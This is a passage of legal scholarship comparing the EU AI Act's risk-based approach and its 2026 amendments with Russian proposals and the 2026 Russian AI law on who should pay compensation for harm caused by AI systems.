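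This two-tier arrangement resembles The Future Society's scheme more than the authors' own, and the threshold depends on current technology, as the authors had feared. The legislators foresaw this problem and allowed the Commission to change the threshold as technology develops, and to designate a model below it if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

For high-risk systems, the legislators kept the idea of a short list but changed the test. Under Article 6, a system in one of the sensitive areas can be exempt from the high-risk group if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or only prepares for an assessment. The provider decides whether an exemption applies, but it must document its reasons and register the system, and authorities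 may ask to see the documentation. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, so the tool that ranks job applicants remains high-risk.

The legislators then postponed many of these rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, blames delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. By October 2026, according to the Parliament's research note, only one of the harmonised standards that the Commission had requested for high-risk systems had appeared. The main dates are now these:

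- The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025.
- The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.
- Most other rules have applied since 2 August 2026.
- A ninth ban, on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026.
- The rules for high-risk systems in the sensitive areas will apply from 2 December 2027.
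- The rules for high-risk systems in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

The developer of the model behind the hiring tool already owes the toolmaker documentation, but the toolmaker's own duties begin only in December 2027. From then on, the two companies must also agree in writing on what information and technical access the toolmaker needs to comply. This answers the authors' criticism about distribution fairly directly. But if the toolmaker sells the tool before that date, the high-risk rules will not apply to it until someone significantly changes its design. If such a tool is meant for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030 even without a design change.

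The Act also partly follows the authors on the bans. It still does not define "subliminal techniques", but the Commission has published guidelines that explain the forbidden practices with examples. The guidelines should help developers, although they do not bind the courts.

Autonomy plays a much smaller part than the authors wanted. The definition of an AI system mentions it, and human oversight of a high-risk system must suit the system's autonomy as well as its risks, but no separate duties depend on it. The 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list that shows which kinds of system a notified body is competent to assess. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026 extend the high-risk classification to agents that work together through linked actions, except for components that are truly separable and do only procedural or preparatory work.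 The Commission thus treats autonomy mostly as something that makes it harder to decide what a system is for.

The legislators did not adopt the authors' strongest proposed controls on models. The Act does not require a licence or an independent audit before release, even for the most capable models, although the Commission may evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so. The Act also does not give researchers a general right of access. Contrary to the authors' position on open release, it exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

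Its rule on training data is narrower than the right the authors proposed. A provider's copyright policy must respect rights-holders' reservations against automated copying, but this does not help people whose data are not protected by copyright. The reservation comes from a 2019 EU copyright directive. Kuteynikov and Izhaev overlook this reservation when they discuss the right to refuse mainly as something companies offer voluntarily.

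The authors' approval of lighter duties has met opposition from people who want even lighter ones. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real". The changes narrow the high-risk group a little, for instance by excluding components that serve only convenience or efficiency and whose failure would endanger nobody. But most of the duties remain, so companies that objected to their content in 2025 have mainly gained time.

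### Is the Act risk-based, and should it be?

Kuteynikov and Izhaev want to refine the Act's risk-based approach, but the legal scholar Martin Ebers holds that the Act is not truly risk-based. A risk-based regulator would weigh a system's possible harm against its benefits, rely on evidence about how often harm occurs, and judge systems case by case. The Act mostly relies on lists that politicians negotiated. For example, it addresses what a medical program might do wrong, but does not make clear whether doctors may use an opaque program because it diagnoses more accurately than one they can understand. Its scope is also odd for a law about risk, since it excludes military AI and leaves self-driving cars largely to other legislation.

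This criticism applies to the authors' proposal too. They would add life-cycle stages and autonomy to the categories, but they offer no data to show that more autonomous systems cause more harm, and they do not ask regulators to count benefits. They come closest to Ebers when they mention, with approval, other scholars' method of building scenarios of harm and then testing whether a restriction is proportionate. Yet categories have an advantage over case-by-case judgement, because a small company can look up a list before it starts work but can only guess how a regulator will weigh harm against benefit. For foundation models, the evidence may not exist when the developer has to act, because many uses come later. Basing duties on capability is then a reasonable substitute for basing them on a risk that nobody can yet measure.

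Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital rights organisation Access Now, objects to the risk-based approach itself. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer and Hidvegi contrast the Act with the GDPR, which they regard as rights-based, and argue that the move to a risk-based approach makes the Act less able to protect human rights. A rights-based law gives a rejected job applicant a claim because of what happened to her, whereas a risk-based law gives companies duties according to the kind of product they sell, so its protection may depend on how the product is classified. If the maker of a hiring tool wrongly declares that it only prepares applications for human review, the company may skip the high-risk duties, and the applicant may have trouble using the Act's right to an explanation, which covers only high-risk systems.

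Rights are also difficult to measure as risks. Regulators can accept a few false alarms from a machine for the sake of its benefits, but an employer that rejects a woman because of her sex has broken the law even if it treats every other applicant fairly. Kuteynikov and Izhaev define risk as risk to human rights and do not discuss whether rights can be measured this way.

Their 2020 proposal for an individual right to an explanation suggests an answer. The 2023 article does not withdraw it, and a state can have both kinds of rule, as the EU does with the GDPR and the AI Act. The order of adoption matters more for Russia. If it adopted the European classification without changing Article 16 of its personal data law, the maker of a hiring tool would have to test and document the tool, but a rejected applicant would still have a right to learn only the procedure.

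## Who should pay for harm caused by AI under Russian law

In their June 2024 article, Izhaev and Kuteynikov use risk groups to decide who should compensate people injured by AI systems. The article covers non-contractual civil liability, a duty to compensate that does not depend on a contract. The authors leave out criminal law because they think any need to change it lies in the distant future.

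A victim may not know whom to sue, because the safety of an AI system can depend on the developer of the model, the firm that collected the data, the firm that adapted the model, the makers of components, the professional user and the owner. Even a victim who sues the right defendant normally has to prove that the defendant's conduct caused the harm, which can be impossible if the system is opaque and keeps learning after the sale.

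### The rules of the Civil Code

Three articles of the Code matter most for harm by AI:

- Under Article 1064, whoever causes harm must pay for it unless they prove that they were not at fault. This is fault-based liability, with fault presumed.
- Under Article 1079, the owner of a "source of increased danger", such as a vehicle, explosives or high-voltage electricity, must pay even without fault. This is strict liability.
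- Under Article 1096, the victim of a defective product may claim from the seller or the manufacturer, and the victim of a defective service from whoever provided it. Fault is again irrelevant, but defendants escape if they prove that the consumer broke the rules for using the product.

Consumer law makes the rule on defects even stricter, because a manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that nobody could have discovered the danger with the scientific knowledge of the time.

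In 2010 the Supreme Court extended Article 1079 to any activity that makes harm more likely because people cannot fully control it. A court can therefore decide case by case whether an AI system qualifies, and the authors think that many could, including driverless vehicles, drones and robot surgeons. The practising lawyers Daneliya and Kurbanov, in *Development of AI regulations in Russia*, likewise expect courts to decide from the circumstances, probably with the help of experts, whether the developer, rights owner, user, manufacturer or service provider is liable, and they see no need for fundamental change. *The AI Law in Russia*, by the law firm BGP Litigation (2026), reported in March 2026 that there was no Russian case law on tracing harm through such a chain of companies, so both sides of the debate argue from the text of the Code.

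### Owner or developer

Izhaev and Kuteynikov oppose the view that Article 1079 should apply to AI generally. By their account, V. A. Laptev argued in 2019 that AI systems are sources of increased danger and that their owners should be strictly liable as a general rule. In 2022, Yulia Kharitonova and two colleagues called this the most logical solution. N. N. Apostolova would apply the article wherever nobody intended the harm.

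Several arguments support this view. A system that learns and acts by itself fits the Supreme Court's description almost word for word. The victim can usually find the owner, whereas the developer may be one of several companies, some of them abroad. The owner also chose to use the machine, profits from it, and can insure against accidents, as Russian car owners must. Finally, courts can apply the rule without waiting for parliament.

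The authors reply that many simple AI systems, such as the robot vacuum cleaner, can't do serious harm, so treating all AI systems as sources of increased danger goes too far. They also cite Kharitonova and colleagues in support of this doubt, which suggests that the two camps hold fairly similar views. They also partly accept a compromise by Bryant Walker Smith and Andrey Neznamov, who would write more precise criteria for such sources into the law.

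Their main objections are to making the owner pay. They argue that owners are in effect just users and do not control how safe a system is, which depends much more on the developers. If owners can't make the system safer, holding them liable can't achieve one of the main purposes of liability, which is to encourage careful conduct. Owner liability may also discourage people from buying AI systems and so hold back the industry.

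The argument about control is convincing for a private person who buys a closed product. It is weaker for a hospital or a haulage company, which decides who operates the machine, how often to service it and whether to use it at all. Strict liability can influence these decisions even if the owner can't change the code. The authors offer no figures on demand. Car owners have long been strictly liable under Article 1079, and people still buy cars. If developers had to pay instead, they would probably raise their prices, so owners would still bear part of the cost.

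Insurance further weakens the argument about demand. Bill No. 512628-8 made it compulsory in experimental regimes and required each programme to set the minimum sum insured and the risks and events covered. A participant pays a known premium instead of risking an unknown sum, and the policy protects the victim if the participant has no money. But this helps only within the experiments, and it does not settle whether the owner or the developer should pay.

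### Liability by risk group

For their own proposal, Izhaev and Kuteynikov use three risk groups instead of the four in the EU draft:

- The law should ban systems with unacceptable risk and punish their development. If one harms somebody anyway, its developer should also pay compensation, whatever the circumstances.
- The developer of a high-risk system should be strictly liable, because such systems can seriously affect people's rights and people therefore need stronger guarantees.
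- For low-risk systems, whoever was at fault should pay, whether that is the developer, the owner or someone else.

Foundation models and general-purpose systems count as low-risk by default. They become high-risk if a company fine-tunes them (trains them further for a particular task) and uses them in a high-risk product. Strict liability may then fall on the model's developer or on the company that fine-tuned it, "depending on the circumstances", which the authors don't specify.

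The proposal would make liability stricter for riskier systems and place it on developers instead of owners, but either change could be made without the other. In October 2020 the European Parliament had recommended the first without fully adopting the second. It wanted strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems and presumed fault for the operators of all others. Its "operators" were mainly those who controlled a system's use, but also included companies that kept supplying it with technology and data.

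Some Russian scholars still combine risk groups with owner liability. In *On Models of Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems Based on Risk Differentiation*, Fedyunin and Peretyatko (2026) want to sort AI by risk much as the EU does, and conclude that owners should be liable for everything their systems decide. They reason that AI can't be a legal person, so the law must treat its acts as the owner's. AI's lack of legal personhood explains why nobody can sue it, but the law could just as well treat its acts as the developer's. Fedyunin and Peretyatko concede that owners may lose interest in using AI, but consider this minor compared with the damage that uncontrolled systems could do to society. Izhaev and Kuteynikov give this loss of interest much more weight, and neither pair tries to measure it.

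### A surgical robot and a chatbot

A private clinic uses a robot that closes wounds by itself while a surgeon watches. The software mistakes an artery for other tissue, and the robot injures the patient before the surgeon can stop it.

Under current law, her best claim is against the clinic as the owner of a source of increased danger. If the court agrees, the clinic must pay even if it did everything right. If the court disagrees, she can argue that the clinic's service was defective. She can also rely on the general rule, under which the clinic avoids liability if it proves that it trained its staff, maintained the robot and supervised the operation properly. A claim against the manufacturer is less certain, because Article 1095 limits the rule on defects to goods and services bought for consumer purposes, and the clinic bought the robot for its business. Izhaev and Kuteynikov do not discuss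 this limit, although it supports their case for a direct claim against the developer.

Under the proposal, the robot would almost certainly be high-risk. Erahtina (2023), in *Approaches to Regulating Relations*, gives surgical robot assistants as an example of high-risk AI in the EU draft. The developer would have to pay however careful it had been, and the patient would not need to show a defect. She would still have to show that the robot caused the injury, rather than the surgeon or her illness. If one company built the arm and another built the software that recognises tissue, she would also have to establish which was the developer.

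The other example is a pet magazine that runs a free chatbot on its website, using another company's language model. The chatbot tells a reader that grapes are safe for dogs. Her dog eats some and falls ill, and she has to pay the vet.

A court would be unlikely to call this chatbot a source of increased danger. Under Article 1064, the magazine would have to pay unless it proved that it was not at fault, for instance because it had tested the answers and told readers to check them with a vet. The reader could also argue that the wrong answer was a defect, for which fault does not matter, but it is uncertain whether that rule covers a free answer. Erahtina puts chatbots in the EU's limited-risk group, which corresponds to low risk in the authors' scheme, so the reader would have the same fault-based claim under that scheme. The magazine would gain some certainty, because nobody could invoke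 Article 1079 against it.

It is less clear what would happen to her claim for a defect. The authors think the current strict liability for defective AI systems is justified, but also say that all low-risk cases should follow the fault-based rules. If the rule on defects still applies to low-risk systems, their makers will often be strictly liable after all. If it no longer applies, the buyer of a faulty smart speaker will lose a right that the buyer of a faulty kettle keeps.

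### Criteria, proof and foundation models

The outcome depends on the risk group, but the article contains no test for assigning a system to one. The authors mention autonomy and the area of use, and leave the classification to a separate study. Erahtina's article shows how much that study would have to cover. Within one hospital, she would treat AI that helps with diagnosis as high-risk and AI that registers patients as limited-risk. She would also consider whether a system learns, how many functions it has and what means of control it includes. When these factors conflict, a developer can't know before an accident whether it would be strictly liable. This is a serious gap, because the authors' first aim is to end legal uncertainty.

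They also contradict themselves about proof. They say that victims of low-risk systems will find fault relatively easy to establish because Russian law presumes it. But when they sum up the proposal, they say that the victim must prove both the defendant's fault and the causal link between that fault and the harm. Article 1064 supports the first statement. The second is probably a slip, since they never argue for abolishing the presumption, but it would matter a great deal to the dog's owner, who does not know how the magazine tested its chatbot. She would have to find a way to get the magazine's testing records, whereas under the presumption the magazine must produce them or lose the case.

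The authors expect low-risk systems to be technically simple and not very autonomous, so that a court can easily tell who did what. The pet chatbot is a counterexample, because its answers may rarely do much harm but it runs on a very complex model. Perhaps nobody can say whether the error came from the training data, later fine-tuning or the magazine's instructions. For high-risk systems the authors propose liability without fault, but the victim still has to prove causation, which the authors say is sometimes impossible.

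Treating foundation models as low-risk is also hard to reconcile with their 2023 article, where they suggested that the most capable models might need an independent audit and a licence. A state could license a model and still require proof of fault after an accident, because an audit is meant to find dangers before release, while liability concerns a particular injury, which usually happens through a product that someone has built with the model. But the authors want one classification to serve both purposes. They write that its main purpose is to set duties in proportion to risk, so a low-risk model should have lighter duties than an audit and a licence. They would need either a separate group for the most capable models or two classifications, one for duties and one for liability.

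### European liability law

The EU has dealt more directly with the problem of proof. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for harm caused by defects, whatever the system's risk group. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

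This could help the clinic's patient more than the authors' proposal if her main difficulty is showing that the robot caused the injury. The directive is also clearer about companies that build on each other's work. The maker of a defective component, which can be software, may be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer.

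In other respects the directive is narrower. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, so it would not compensate a job applicant whom a hiring tool rejected because of her sex. The authors' rule for high-risk systems could compensate her, since they define risk by reference to human rights. The dog's owner might also get nothing under the directive, because its preamble excludes mere information from the definition of a product. The directive also generally lets manufacturers argue that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, a defence that Russian consumer law excludes.

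In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. If a victim proved that a company had breached certain duties of care, the court could have presumed that the breach led to what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on national law.

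### The Russian law of 2026

Russia came close to adopting a general liability rule for AI in 2026. Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026) reports that in February the office of Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said a planned framework law would settle who is liable for algorithms' errors. On 18 March the Ministry of Digital Development published a draft that named the risk-based approach among its seven principles. According to BGP Litigation, systems would be assessed on their purpose, the likelihood and scale of harm, their autonomy, their influence on legally significant decisions and the kind of information they used.

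The draft did not set up risk groups with rules for each. Pashchenko objects in *Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) that the draft left the criteria to later by-laws and did not clearly distinguish legal regimes by level of risk. Like Izhaev and Kuteynikov, the ministry postponed this task.

Its liability rule was also quite unlike theirs, because it depended on fault at every level of risk. According to a summary by the law firm KKMP (2026), each participant would be liable in proportion to its fault. Developers, operators and service owners would be liable for an unlawful result if they knew or should have known it was possible, unless they proved they had taken exhaustive measures to prevent it. Operators would not be liable for hidden defects. By KKMP's reading, a company that builds its own product on someone else's model, such as the pet magazine, would usually be an operator.

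The patient in the clinic might have received nothing under these rules. The clinic, as operator, could have argued that the defect was hidden, and the developer could have argued that it had taken exhaustive measures. She would still have had to rely on Article 1079 for compensation. The draft let an operator that had paid compensation recover the money from the developer, but only for defects the operator could not have discovered with reasonable care. Since the draft did not make the operator liable for hidden defects, this right would have mattered mainly when another law had made the operator pay.

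None of this became law. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the presidential council on civil legislation criticised the original draft, finding among other things that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code. The drafters then removed the provisions on liability. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, adopted the new text on 8 July as a law "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies". Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the president signed the law and that it was officially published on 26 July. Its main provisions have applied since 1 September 2026.

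Thotahewage and Tarasenko's *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026) points out that the law has only 13 articles and covers only large foundation models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. The law gives special status to "sovereign" models, which a Russian company must develop at every stage, and to "national" models, which may include foreign open-source components. From March 2027, developers of both kinds must take security measures, set operating rules and keep technical documentation. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) adds that a company that further develops an existing model may also count as a developer.

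The law thus almost reverses the authors' priorities. They put the surgical robot in the strict group and the foundation model in the lenient one, whereas the law may cover the language model behind the pet chatbot but not a robot that runs on small, specialised software. The law's documentation duties may help some victims prove fault, but the law does not change who has to pay.

Compensation therefore still depends on the Civil Code rules that Izhaev and Kuteynikov described in 2024. The state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta wrote in July that who is responsible for AI would be worked out later, and www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that the drafters had left this question to subordinate acts. Such acts could specify safety duties, and a breach would help a victim win a fault-based claim. They could not introduce Izhaev and Kuteynikov's main proposal, because under Article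 1064 only a statute can make someone pay without fault.
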